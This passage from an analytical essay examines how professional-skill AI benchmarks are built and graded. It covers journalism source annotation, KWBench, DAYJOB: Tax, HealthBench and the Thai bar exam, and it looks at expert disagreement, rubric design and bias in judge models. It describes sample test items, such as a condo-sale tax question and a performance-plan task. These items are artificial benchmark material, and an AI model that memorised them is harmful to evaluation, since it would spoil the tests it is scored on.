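Designers can't skip the last two steps, because people's standards change while they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this "criteria drift". Shankar and her colleagues built a tool that suggests criteria for a language model's task, asks the user to mark outputs as good or bad, and picks the automatic checks that best match those marks. The nine industry practitioners who tried it needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also led them to add criteria and reinterpret the ones they had.

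An expert's first 20 grades may follow different standards from the last 20. The obvious remedy is to settle the criteria and then regrade everything. People may also think of some criteria only after seeing a particular mistake, so a rubric based on the mistakes of 2024's models may miss those of newer models.

A good criterion also needs a suitable item. Evidence-centred design, which Robert Mislevy and his colleagues developed for educational tests, starts with the claim the tester wants to make about a person. The tester then decides what behaviour would support the claim, and only then looks for tasks that would bring it out. Yu Lu Liu and colleagues adapted this approach for AI benchmarks in *ECBD* (2024). They ask designers to describe and justify their choices about the capability being tested, the items, how models receive them, how the items combine into a test, and the scoring.

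The housing example tests whether the model notices hidden interests, so the instructions can't mention conflicts of interest. If they did, the item would test whether the model can use a hint. The benchmark also needs stories whose sources have no hidden interests, because otherwise a model that flagged every source would get full marks.

When designers are vague about what their benchmarks measure, benchmarks on the same subject can seem to contradict each other. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compares five tests of models' skill at history, where some benchmarks suggest expert-level performance and others show dramatic failures. Both results could be correct if the tests measure different skills.

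### Naming what reporters do without thinking

Researchers at Santa Clara University have tried to make a similar unwritten practice testable. Reporters usually tell readers why someone is in a story, for example that the person teaches at the school or lost a house in the flood. Journalism had no standard term for this text, so *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations* (Vincent, Shi and Fang, 2026) calls it "source justification". It matters most for people without an impressive title, such as tenants or former prisoners, because it gives readers a reason to listen to them. A model that could find it reliably could check thousands of stories to see whose experience they include.

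Trained students found 645 statements in 43 news articles that the reporters had attributed to sources. For each one, they recorded the source's type, name and title, and the justification. Thirteen models then did the same job with the same written definitions, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Software compared the models' entries with the students'. For justifications, it scored how similar the two texts were in meaning and accepted any pair above a threshold.

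| Element | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the statement | 61.8% | 83.7% |
| Type of source | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| Name of source | 79.9% | 89.8% |
| Title of source | 79.8% | 89.5% |
| Source justification | 27.9% | 56.2% |

Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score for justifications, and even that probably overstates its performance. The last four rows seem to cover only the statements that a model found, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% for type after finding 62% of the statements. If so, Claude 4 Sonnet, which found 77%, got the justification right for about 43% of all the statements.

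A bigger problem is that half of the statements have no justification, so the right entry is a blank. The scoring apparently gives credit for correct blanks in the title column, because 53% of statements have no title and the models still scored 80% or more. If it treats justifications the same way, a model that left the whole column blank would score about 50% and beat 11 of the 13 models without identifying a single justification. Separate scores for statements with and without a justification would show whether models miss justifications or report ones that aren't there.

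### Weak models or an unsettled definition?

The best argument that the models are to blame is that people could do the task consistently. Two students independently annotated 100 of the statements, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 for justifications. The models also made mistakes unrelated to the new term. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 all missed a sentence in which "several of them said" they were confused by some arrests. Vincent and colleagues found that the better models did well when the justification was next to the statement but often returned nothing when it was in another paragraph.

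However, the students had more help than the models, which had only the written definition. The students also practised on other articles and went over their mistakes together, which probably taught them conventions that the definition leaves out. The students' agreement therefore shows that the definition works when combined with training, and the definition alone may not contain all the knowledge that the project was meant to record.

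Several published examples suggest that the definition needs more work. One article about voting rights in Nebraska quotes a man called King on what voting means to him. The students' justification is that his first chance to vote will come in the 2024 election. GPT-4.1 answered that he was an outreach specialist who had come off probation in August, which the report counts as wrong. Many editors would accept probation as a reason to quote someone in a story about former felons.

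In another case, the New York Times reported a complaint by OpenAI's Sam Altman, citing an email it had seen. The students counted the mention of the email as the justification, and three models lost the point by leaving the column blank. But the definition excludes phrases such as "said by email", which only show how the reporter got the information, so the models' answer seems at least as faithful to it as the students'. The instructions also say that an annotator "may" copy a source's justification from an earlier statement, so two people could both follow them and fill in different rows.

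*Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (Vincent, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the benchmark, which used 34 articles and a differently worded definition. One article, about a Vermont bill against hair discrimination, quotes a student called Aaliyah Wilburn. In 2025, the reference justification for her first statement was that she was a senior at a local high school. In 2026, it was that she had faced more hair discrimination since moving to Vermont. The second justification is better, but a model that gave the same answer both times could have been marked right in one version and wrong in the other.

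Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B all scored 12 to 14 percentage points higher on justifications in the 2026 version. The definition, articles and prompts had all changed, so it isn't clear which change raised the scores. Still, revising the test raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by more than the 7 points that separated it from Claude 4 Sonnet. When Vincent and colleagues merged the title and justification columns in the 2025 version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score also rose, from 36% to 51%.

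The definition therefore seems to explain a good part of the gap, though nobody has measured how much. A simple test would be to show journalists who had not worked on the benchmark the students' and the models' conflicting answers, without saying who wrote which, and ask them which better explains why the source is in the story. If they often chose the models' answers, the reference answers would need to change.

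The team planned to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 next, but a search found no scores for newer models. The 56% figure is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, especially with reasoning switched on.

### Noticing what nobody asked about

The models in the Santa Clara test were told what to look for, but professionals also have to notice things that nobody has mentioned. *KWBench* (Maloo, April 2026) tests this with 223 tasks, each with an obvious approach that is wrong, in areas such as acquisitions, contract negotiations and clinical pharmacy.

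One task is to write a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer. He is technically strong, but three colleagues have quit because of him. The files also show that he once sued a former employer for wrongful termination and that he alone understands three critical systems. A manager would normally set goals such as "participate in code reviews" and ask colleagues for feedback. But this engineer could later claim in court that his colleagues refused to cooperate or conspired against him. According to Maloo, the plan should therefore set objective goals that he can meet on his own, and one of them should be to document his systems. Every leading model wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

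In structured consultations, practitioners talked through the tasks and explained what they would look at first, which mistakes were common and what distinguished a senior person's answer from a merely competent one. At least three language models then drafted criteria from notes of the consultations, and Maloo chose the best. Many of the criteria check whether the answer avoids a specific mistake, because it is often easier to agree on what counts as a mistake than on what a perfect answer would be.

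The files also needed editing because some of them gave away the answer. One described a contract's terms as "surprisingly loose". Maloo replaced such comments with the raw facts and rewrote any line that stood out from the surrounding text.

Each rubric has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" ones and five "ideal" ones. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise:

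score = 0.40 + 0.35 × share of good-to-have criteria met + 0.25 × share of ideal criteria met

An answer that meets all the mandatory criteria, four of the good-to-have ones and two of the ideal ones scores 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.78. An answer fails if it misses any mandatory criterion.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, meeting all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks, followed by GPT-5.4 with 21.1%. On the tasks where Opus scored zero, it still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria, so it often produced thorough work that missed something essential.

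These pass rates may understate how well the models did. If a model had an independent 77.5% chance of meeting each mandatory criterion, it would meet all five only 28% of the time. The judge's errors compound in the same way. Gemini 3 Flash graded everything, and if it wrongly failed 5% of good answers on each criterion, even a perfect answer would score zero 23% of the time. But the published scores are also somewhat generous, because they come from each model's best run out of three.

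Maloo argues that the models know the relevant concepts but don't apply them unless prompted. That is plausible, but the study didn't include the same tasks with hints, so its results don't show whether the models failed to notice a problem or failed to solve it. No human experts took the test either, and some would surely have missed the lawsuit.

KWBench's choice of tasks is a more serious weakness. The obvious approach is always wrong, so a model could improve its score by being suspicious of everyone. In a real office, most employees on performance plans have never sued anyone, and treating them all as future opponents would be unpleasant and probably counterproductive. A better benchmark would pair each task with an almost identical one in which the conventional answer is right, and award the point only if the model gets both right.

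### A deadline the client didn't ask about

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) introduces a newer benchmark, DAYJOB: Tax, which tests the same skill in tax work. It has 50 assignments and 1,789 files. Tax experts created the assignments from real workflows, and each assignment went through three layers of expert review.

In one assignment, a client called Anna wants to sell her condominium, which she moved out of in August 2024. She asks whether October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both of Anna's dates qualify, but a sale after August 2027 would not, because she would have lived there for less than two of the previous five years.

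GPT-6 Astra correctly answered that either date would work for Anna, but in five attempts it never included the August 2027 deadline. Claude Opus 5.5 included it every time. Property sales often fall through, so a good adviser would warn her about the deadline, even though her question doesn't strictly require it.

The hidden issues in the other assignments are in different places. One client owns a company that services silos and believes it operates only in Alabama, but a dispatch log lists its crews working in five states, so it could owe tax in all of them. The model has to compare what the client believes with what is in the records, whereas in Anna's case it has to know the rule and think about what could go wrong.

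An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria for the assignment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with a pass rate of 10.8%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. Surge AI's leaderboard page, *Benchmarks*, still had the same three on top in late November. With five attempts at each of the 50 assignments, the gap between first and third place would be only four attempts out of 250.

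The 95% rule is strict, but it gives no special protection to the most important criterion. If Anna's assignment had 20 equally weighted criteria, an answer that left out the deadline could still pass with 19, while one that included it could fail because of two small mistakes. KWBench's mandatory criteria handle this better, if the designer has chosen the right ones.

Surge AI sells training data and experts' work to AI developers, and a test on which the best model fails nine times out of ten helps advertise both. The company has published the dataset, so outsiders can at least check whether the criteria are reasonable.

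### Can a model write the criteria?

Interviewing experts and writing rubrics by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs tested this in *The Coverage Selection Gap* (November 2026), using work from Harvey LAB, a public benchmark of more than 1,200 legal tasks by the legal AI company Harvey. Each task has instructions, a set of documents and a rubric written by hand.

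They used 20 tasks, mostly about due diligence, which means checking a company or supplier before a deal. They developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on the other four. In one task, the model has to use eight documents, including a draft contract and internal emails, to write a memo about a supplier. The experts' rubric for this task has 73 criteria, such as whether the summary states the total contract value of $43.2 million.

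GPT-5.6 Sol proposed criteria by reading the documents in several ways. It went through the contracts clause by clause, followed each company or person from one document to the next, and checked whether important facts would need to appear in the finished work. It also suggested criteria freely and added missing details to earlier suggestions. This produced 336 to 478 criteria per task, which together covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. On the development tasks, each new way of searching raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while producing more criteria in the same ways raised it by at most 1.5.

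A rubric with 400 criteria is too long to be practical, so the researchers also had to select among them. They ranked each criterion by how closely it resembled its five nearest neighbours, assuming that the model would repeat important points. The full set covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria, but the top 60 covered only 34.9%. When the researchers used the experts' rubric to make the selection, 60 criteria were enough to reach 87.6%. The low coverage therefore came from the ranking, since the model had generated most of the right criteria.

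The ranking was crude, which makes the result less surprising. It favoured criteria that resembled each other, so it would tend to pick the same point several times and rank an important point low if the model made it only once. A better method might close much of the gap. The study also had only four test tasks, and it used the same model to write the criteria and to check whether they matched the experts'.

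Still, the result fits what Schön wrote about professional skill. A patient reader can find 400 things to check in a pile of contracts, but it takes experience to know which 60 matter. This suggests having a model propose criteria and an expert cross most of them out. At 20 seconds each, 400 criteria would take a bit over two hours, probably less time than writing a rubric from scratch. The expert should first write down the most important points without looking at the list, because a long list of plausible suggestions makes it easy to overlook what is missing. In Anna's case, a search of her documents might not turn up the August 2027 deadline, which follows from a tax rule and a sale date that nobody has proposed.

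### What remains hard to itemise

Taste is hard to turn into criteria, but people can still judge it. Surge AI also runs Hemingway-bench, in which professional writers assess models' creative, business and everyday writing for qualities such as taste and originality. The models receive chess-style ratings, and the top few are too close to rank with confidence. The method resembles the informal "vibe-based" checks that reporters described at the Northwestern workshop, with more judges and better records. Editors can use the ratings to see which model good writers prefer, but the ratings don't show developers what to fix and may change with different judges.

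Timing is harder to test because the right answer is hard to know. A reporter might have to decide whether to phone a bereaved family today or wait until after the funeral. If the family refuses to talk, nobody can check whether they would have agreed a week later. A designer could use past decisions that experienced reporters agree were mistakes, but these would mostly be obvious mistakes. Experts also tend to judge a decision more harshly once they know it turned out badly, so the designer should hide the outcome from them.

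Whether a model asks a client a question is somewhat easier to test. In another DAYJOB: Tax assignment, a separating couple wanted to know how to divide their retirement accounts. Claude Opus 5.5 told them that they weren't legally married and advised them to keep the accounts separate, which Surge AI describes as a plan built on an unverified assumption. A designer could turn this into an interactive item by leaving out the couple's marital status, having another model play the client, and giving the tested model points for asking about it.

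The designer would then have to stop models from asking about everything. The Indian health organizations wanted chatbots to ask for missing details, but a client who receives 30 questions will look for another adviser. One solution is to deduct points for each question whose answer wouldn't change the advice. In principle, a question is worth asking if the expected cost of a wrong assumption exceeds the value of the time the client spends answering. If there is a 5% chance that the couple are married after all, and the mistake would cost them $10,000, asking is worth up to $500 to them. The calculation is easy, but an adviser first has to notice the assumption and guess how likely it is to be wrong.

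## What happens when professionals disagree about a good answer?

Two tax advisers could disagree about whether it was worth asking the separating couple if they were married. A model would gain a point for asking if one of them wrote the rubric, but might lose a point for wasting the client's time if the other did. Any benchmark that relies on expert judgement has this problem, and the right response depends on why the experts disagree.

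Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to take for back pain. Two doctors grade the answer against the criterion "gives safe advice about the dose", and only one of them passes it. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Cause | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One doctor missed the sentence about the daily maximum | Point it out and regrade |
| Vague criterion | One doctor thinks "safe" includes a warning about stomach bleeding | Rewrite the criterion |
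| Missing context | The user gave no age, so the doctors pictured different patients | Add the age to the item |
| Professional opinion | One doctor would suggest a higher dose than the other for the same patient | Accept both views, or report both |

All four cases produce the same record of one pass and one fail. To tell them apart, the designer has to ask the graders for their reasons, preferably while they still remember them.

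### How much of the agreement is luck?

Suppose two physicians grade 100 answers. Both pass 60, both fail 20, and they disagree on the other 20, where each passes 10 that the other fails. Their raw agreement is 80/100, or 0.80.

Some of that is luck. Each physician passes 70 answers in total, so if they graded at random but kept the same pass rates, both would pass an answer 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Their agreement by chance would therefore be 0.58. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two graders, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

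kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Kappa corrects agreement for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. Random verdicts would agree 56% of the time on GDPval's scale, so the same correction turns the graders' 71% agreement into about 0.34.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. Suppose the physicians had both passed 80 answers and each failed a different 10 of the other 20. Raw agreement would still be 0.80, but each would now pass 90% of answers, chance agreement would be 0.82, and kappa would be about −0.11. The physicians would never have agreed on which answers were bad, and a benchmark needs graders who can do that. It's best to publish raw agreement and kappa along with the pass rate.

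Professionals often disagree in their ordinary work too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed with the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time, and only 48% of the time for one borderline condition. In trials of the American psychiatric manual, agreement between clinicians diagnosing major depression had a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A benchmark designer who expects experts to agree almost perfectly about a chatbot's advice is expecting more agreement than they reach when diagnosing patients.

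### How OpenAI built and checked HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has the largest public record of professionals disagreeing about models' answers. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, covering 26 specialties, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each conversation is between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional, and the model being tested writes the next reply.

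Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation in HealthBench. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, or nearly ten per conversation, according to National Law Review's article *HealthBench*. The conversations fall under seven themes, including emergency referrals and global health. HealthBench scores answers along five dimensions, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), and has a "Hard" subset of 1,000 conversations.

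OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge. To check it, the company had physicians grade answers against 34 "consensus" criteria that several physicians had agreed on and that apply to many conversations. The resulting dataset has 29,511 cases, each with a conversation, an answer and one criterion. 186 of the physicians gave a total of 60,896 verdicts.

The graders disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They also passed 77% of answers, so much of their agreement must have been due to chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.36 if we treat every case as having two graders, as 94% do.

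OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with the physicians using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. Each F1 score combines precision, the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct, and recall, the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. In the example of 100 answers, if we take the first physician's verdicts as correct, the second would score 0.86 for passes and 0.67 for fails, for a macro F1 of 0.76.

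As a judge, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with the physicians. The physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when compared with each other, depending on the theme, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. Newer judges give similar results. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build open medical models, the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on the same data, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

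This is good evidence that a model judge can replace a randomly chosen physician on these criteria. But two graders with the same macro F1 can make different kinds of mistakes. When *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade a model that OpenAI had already tested, the score on the consensus criteria was 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's. On the criteria written for individual conversations, Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1. Differences in how the two teams ran the model may explain part of the gap, but the *MeditronFO* team's decision not to compare its scores with published ones still seems wise.

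The check also covers only the 34 consensus criteria. The physicians in this dataset never graded the conversation-specific criteria, so we can't use their verdicts to tell whether Gemma or GPT-4.1 is right about those.

### Why did the physicians disagree?

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for explanations of the disagreement in the 60,896 verdicts and found that the most obvious ones mattered very little. Differences between lenient and strict physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed clearly from each other.

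Missing context mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty involved:

| Type of uncertainty | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| The conversation lacks information or is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, real medical uncertainty made no difference. One possible reason is that physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even when they would choose different treatments. The physicians judged the answer against the criteria and never had to say what they would have done themselves.

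Designers should usually add the facts an item is missing. But if every item gives the patient's age, the benchmark can't test whether a model asks for it. Some items should therefore leave out a fact on purpose, like the tax item without the couple's marital status.

Filling the gaps wouldn't remove most of the disagreement, though. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not predict disagreement from the length of the answer, the wording of the criterion or the meaning of the text. Differences between physicians and between criteria left about 82% of the variation in verdicts unexplained. Some of that could be real differences of opinion about particular cases, and some could be inconsistency, where the same physician would judge the same case differently on another day. In one study Borgohain and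 Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency. Having each grader repeat 50 cases a month later would be an inexpensive way to find out.

### HealthBench Professional

*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's newer benchmark for clinicians, made up of 525 conversations in which physicians used ChatGPT for advice on patients, for paperwork or for medical research. Before scoring began, three or more physicians wrote the rubric for each conversation and settled their differences over three rounds. The team chose the conversations from 15,079 candidates, favouring those that were difficult for OpenAI's own models. In about a third, the physicians were deliberately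 trying to make the model fail.

Other physicians, matched to each question by specialty, also answered all 525 conversations, with web access and unlimited time. The best system, GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored 59, which was higher than they did. Disagreement may explain some of that gap, because a physician loses points for handling the patient differently from the people who wrote the rubric.

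Long answers tend to meet more criteria, so the benchmark adjusts for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

Answers from that report's own model average 4,400 characters, and an answer of that length loses about 7 points out of 100. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.8 after the adjustment.

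Newer models do somewhat better. *InclusionMed* (November 2026), a project that tests models on several medical benchmarks, broke the results down by type of expertise:

| | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Medical calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78.5 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 51.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
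| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 |

Most of the ten leading models did worst on the criteria about gathering and clarifying information. Physicians also disagreed most about asking for missing context on the original HealthBench, splitting on 30% of cases.

*InclusionMed* left the original HealthBench out of its index because that benchmark no longer separates models well. In OpenAI's 2025 figures, scores ran from 32.0 for GPT-4o to 67.2 for GPT-5 with reasoning. By November 2026, the scores of eight current models, including some small ones, had a standard deviation of 4 points or less. With scores this close, a change of judge could easily reorder the models.

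### When the marking rules don't cover the answer

The physicians' disagreement was scattered over thousands of cases. A study of the Thai bar exam found a much more orderly kind. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 essay answers. Each grader received the question, the official marking rules, a model answer and the candidate's essay. The examiners had written the questions and model answers before anyone sat the exam, so the language models could not have seen them in training.

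The rules give each essay up to ten marks, depending on whether the conclusion is right and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns 7 or 8 if the reasoning is "good" but at most 1 if it is "unusable".

The examiners and the models all gave similar marks on ten of the essays. The other five responded to a question about a company director's authority, whose answer depended on an exception for outsiders who act in good faith. Some candidates reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule, not the section containing the exception. The marking rules don't cover this omission. Examiners B and C treated it as a minor flaw and gave 6 to 8. Examiner A thought that an argument without the decisive section was barely an argument, and gave 1 or 2.

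The examiners' marks had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 on the ten uncontroversial essays and −0.34 on the other five. Krippendorff's alpha works like kappa but can handle marks out of ten and more than two graders.

Both readings are coherent, neither side made a mistake, and a law firm could reasonably want either kind of examiner. But nearly all the models sided with B and C. On the three most disputed essays, 22 of the 26 models gave average marks between 5 and 8, close to B's and C's. Three fell between the two camps. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, at 2.33, came near A, though it didn't stay within A's range. Eight of the models had also sat the exam as candidates, and their results had no bearing on which side they took.

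The study had only three examiners. A disagreed with the other two, but most of another panel might have agreed with A. Akarajaradwong and colleagues deliberately didn't have the examiners discuss the rules before marking, because benchmarks usually treat a single expert's verdict as the truth without checking it against a colleague's. A short discussion might have prevented the disagreement, but it would also have hidden the gap in the rules.

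### How the reference answer makes a judge look good or bad

Examiner B was the main marker for the disputed question. If a benchmark had used B's marks as the reference, a model judge that gave these essays 7 would have looked excellent. If the Bar Council had happened to give the question to A, that judge would have been at least five marks out on every essay, and GPT-5.4 Nano would have looked like the better judge, even though neither judge's marks had changed.

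Averaging the examiners' marks makes the problem of disagreement worse in one respect. Marks of 1.5, 7 and 7 average about 5.2, so the judge rated most accurate against that average would be one that gave a mark none of the examiners gave.

Designers usually test several models as judges and choose the one that agrees best with a human panel. On disputed items, this favors the majority's view, because a judge that graded like A would agree less with the panel. The designer may then report that several judges agree closely with each other. Three leading models had an alpha of 0.77 across the 15 essays, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. The models' higher agreement is more likely to come from grading the same way on the one question that divided the professionals than from being better graders.

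HealthBench has a milder version of the problem. When two physicians disagree about a case, a judge can match only one of them. If 22.5% of cases split this way, even a perfect judge could match only about 89% of the physicians' verdicts. A designer can raise this limit by dropping the disputed cases, but that makes the judge look more reliable without improving it.

### Which remedy fits which disagreement?

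Designers have several ways to turn conflicting verdicts into a score. The disputed Thai essays show how much the choice matters:

| Remedy | Reference mark for the disputed essays |
|---|---|
| Adjudication | Whatever the examiners settle on after discussion |
| Majority vote | 6–8 |
| Clearer marking rules | 1–2 or 6–8, depending on what the Bar Council decides |
| Several accepted answers | 1–2 and 6–8 both count as right |
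| Reporting the spread | Two scores, one under each reading |

Adjudication, in which graders discuss their differences until they agree, works best for errors. A doctor who missed a sentence will usually change her verdict when a colleague points to it. It works less well for differences of opinion, because the more senior or more stubborn person may simply win, leaving a final rubric that looks unanimous. Designers who use adjudication should keep the verdicts that people gave before the discussion, so that others can see where they originally disagreed.

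Majority voting is cheaper than having graders meet to resolve their disagreements. It also corrects most careless mistakes. If three graders each make an independent mistake 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 3% of the time. But voting can't correct a misunderstanding that most graders share, and it discards minority views, even reasonable ones. It also requires at least three graders to break ties, and most HealthBench cases have only two.

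When professionals would make different choices and each would be fine, the natural solution is to accept several answers. A rubric could accept either of two treatments if the answer gives a sound reason for its choice. But the list of acceptable answers could keep growing until almost anything passes, so each one should have a practitioner who is willing to defend it.

Some designers avoid the problem by leaving out tasks on which professionals might disagree. *Xpertbench* (2026), ByteDance's benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and education, kept only tasks with clear criteria for success and excluded those that depended on subjective preference. LegalBench likewise accepted only questions with objectively correct answers. This makes the scores easier to defend, but the benchmarks then omit the situations in which people most want a professional's judgement.

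Reporting the range of scores across experts keeps their disagreement visible. Suppose experts disagree about 20 of 100 criteria, and a model clearly meets 72 of the other 80. Its score is between 72 and 92, depending on whose verdicts count. Even with a range this wide, a buyer can confidently choose this model over a second one that scores lower under every expert's verdicts. If the ranking changes from one expert to the next, the buyer should know that before paying for either model.

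These remedies work best in sequence. Graders should first work independently and write down their reasons. They can then correct errors through discussion, and the designer can add missing facts and fix unclear criteria. Any remaining disagreement probably reflects professional opinion, and the designer should report it instead of settling it by vote.

### Do clearer rubrics help?

Rewriting a vague criterion seems like the most obvious improvement, and it would be convenient if a model could do it. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 in *Agreement Without Alignment*, using three datasets that people had already graded: news summaries, HealthBench answers and chatbot conversations.

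The researchers first split each rubric into separate requirements. Five model judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google graded a sample, which revealed the requirements they disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote 23 of these after seeing examples the judges had disagreed on and the reasons they gave. As a control, it also rewrote 23 requirements that this procedure had not selected. The judges then graded new items with each version of the rubric.

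On news summaries, rewriting the disputed requirements raised the judges' agreement with each other from an alpha of 0.58 to about 0.65. Rewriting the other requirements made almost no difference, so the procedure had found the right requirements to edit. But rewriting the disputed requirements did not bring the judges' rankings closer to those of the experts who had rated the same summaries. The match was slightly worse than before, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

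On HealthBench, the rewriting didn't even make the judges agree with each other. Their agreement with physicians also fell slightly, though again this could have been chance. This fits Borgohain and Mariathas's finding that the criterion accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, which suggests that wording wasn't the main problem and better wording couldn't have fixed it.

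The likely explanation for the result on summaries is that a vague phrase such as "well organised" can be read in several ways. The editing model picked one reading and spelled it out, and the judges all followed it. The model never saw the experts' ratings, so nothing ensured that its reading matched theirs.

An important limitation of the experiment is that the experts had rated the summaries under the original, vaguer wording. Even an excellent rewrite might therefore have moved the judges away from the experts' ratings. A fairer test would have experts regrade the summaries with the new rubric. Revising the guidelines for NewsBench did make its experts agree more.

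So the experiment is a good reason not to let models clarify a rubric on their own, but a weak argument against clear rubrics. In the Thai case, the Bar Council could add a sentence telling examiners what to do about a missing section. That would be useful because the Council has the authority to decide what a good lawyer must cite. If a language model wrote the sentence, the judges might agree just as well, but they would be applying a standard that nobody in the profession had chosen.

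### Can specific criteria remove the disagreement?

Experts can agree very well when they have little to interpret. In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 80 tasks, with 15 to 60 criteria for each. They spent 10 to 20 hours on a task and weren't allowed to use language models. Reviewers asked for improvements to 41% of the criteria. Other experts from the same field then graded the answers again in a check of 1,127 verdicts. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.912, far higher than any agreement physicians reached on HealthBench.

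One of the finance criteria is that the answer "states that a breach of IFFIm's liquidity policy could negatively impact IFFIm's rating profile". (IFFIm is a fund that raises money for vaccines.) Anyone who can read a financial memo can check whether it includes that statement. The graders didn't have to decide whether a memo without it would be a bad memo, which is much harder. A kappa of 0.912 means they agreed on which criteria an answer met. To find out whether experts agree on what a good answer contains, two of them would have to write rubrics for the same task without seeing each other's.

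### Do model judges have favourites?

Disagreement between a judge and the experts does more damage if it favours particular models. *ProfBench* describes an extreme case in another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with more than 97% of the available points on every dimension.

To measure a judge's favouritism, Wang, Jung and colleagues had experts grade answers by OpenAI's o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, then calculated for each model how much more often the judge passed a criterion than the experts did. The bias index is the difference between the highest and lowest figures. Suppose a judge passes o3's answers 5 percentage points more often than the experts, Grok's 1 point more often and DeepSeek's 2 points less often. Its bias index is 5 − (−2) = 7 points. A judge that was 5 points too generous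 to every model would have a bias index of zero, which makes sense because its mistakes wouldn't change the ranking.

Each judge's score was its macro F1 minus the bias index. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 78.2%, but a small open-weight OpenAI model was only 1.5 points behind and cost $0.50 to run, compared with $41.46 for Gemini. Letting judges reason for longer generally brought them closer to the experts but also made them more biased, usually in favour of o3. The index covers only the three models whose answers the experts graded, so a judge that treats those fairly might still favour a newer one.

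This test would be worth repeating on HealthBench Professional. Its judge, GPT-5.4, is an OpenAI model, and two OpenAI models lead the table of scores above. PhysicianBench requires models to work with patient records, and part of the result is checked by software. On that benchmark, *InclusionMed* found that GPT-6 Astra completed 46% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 61%. The two benchmarks test different skills, so the difference in results isn't evidence that the judge favours OpenAI models. But grading the same HealthBench Professional answers with judges from other companies would cost little and would settle most of the doubt.

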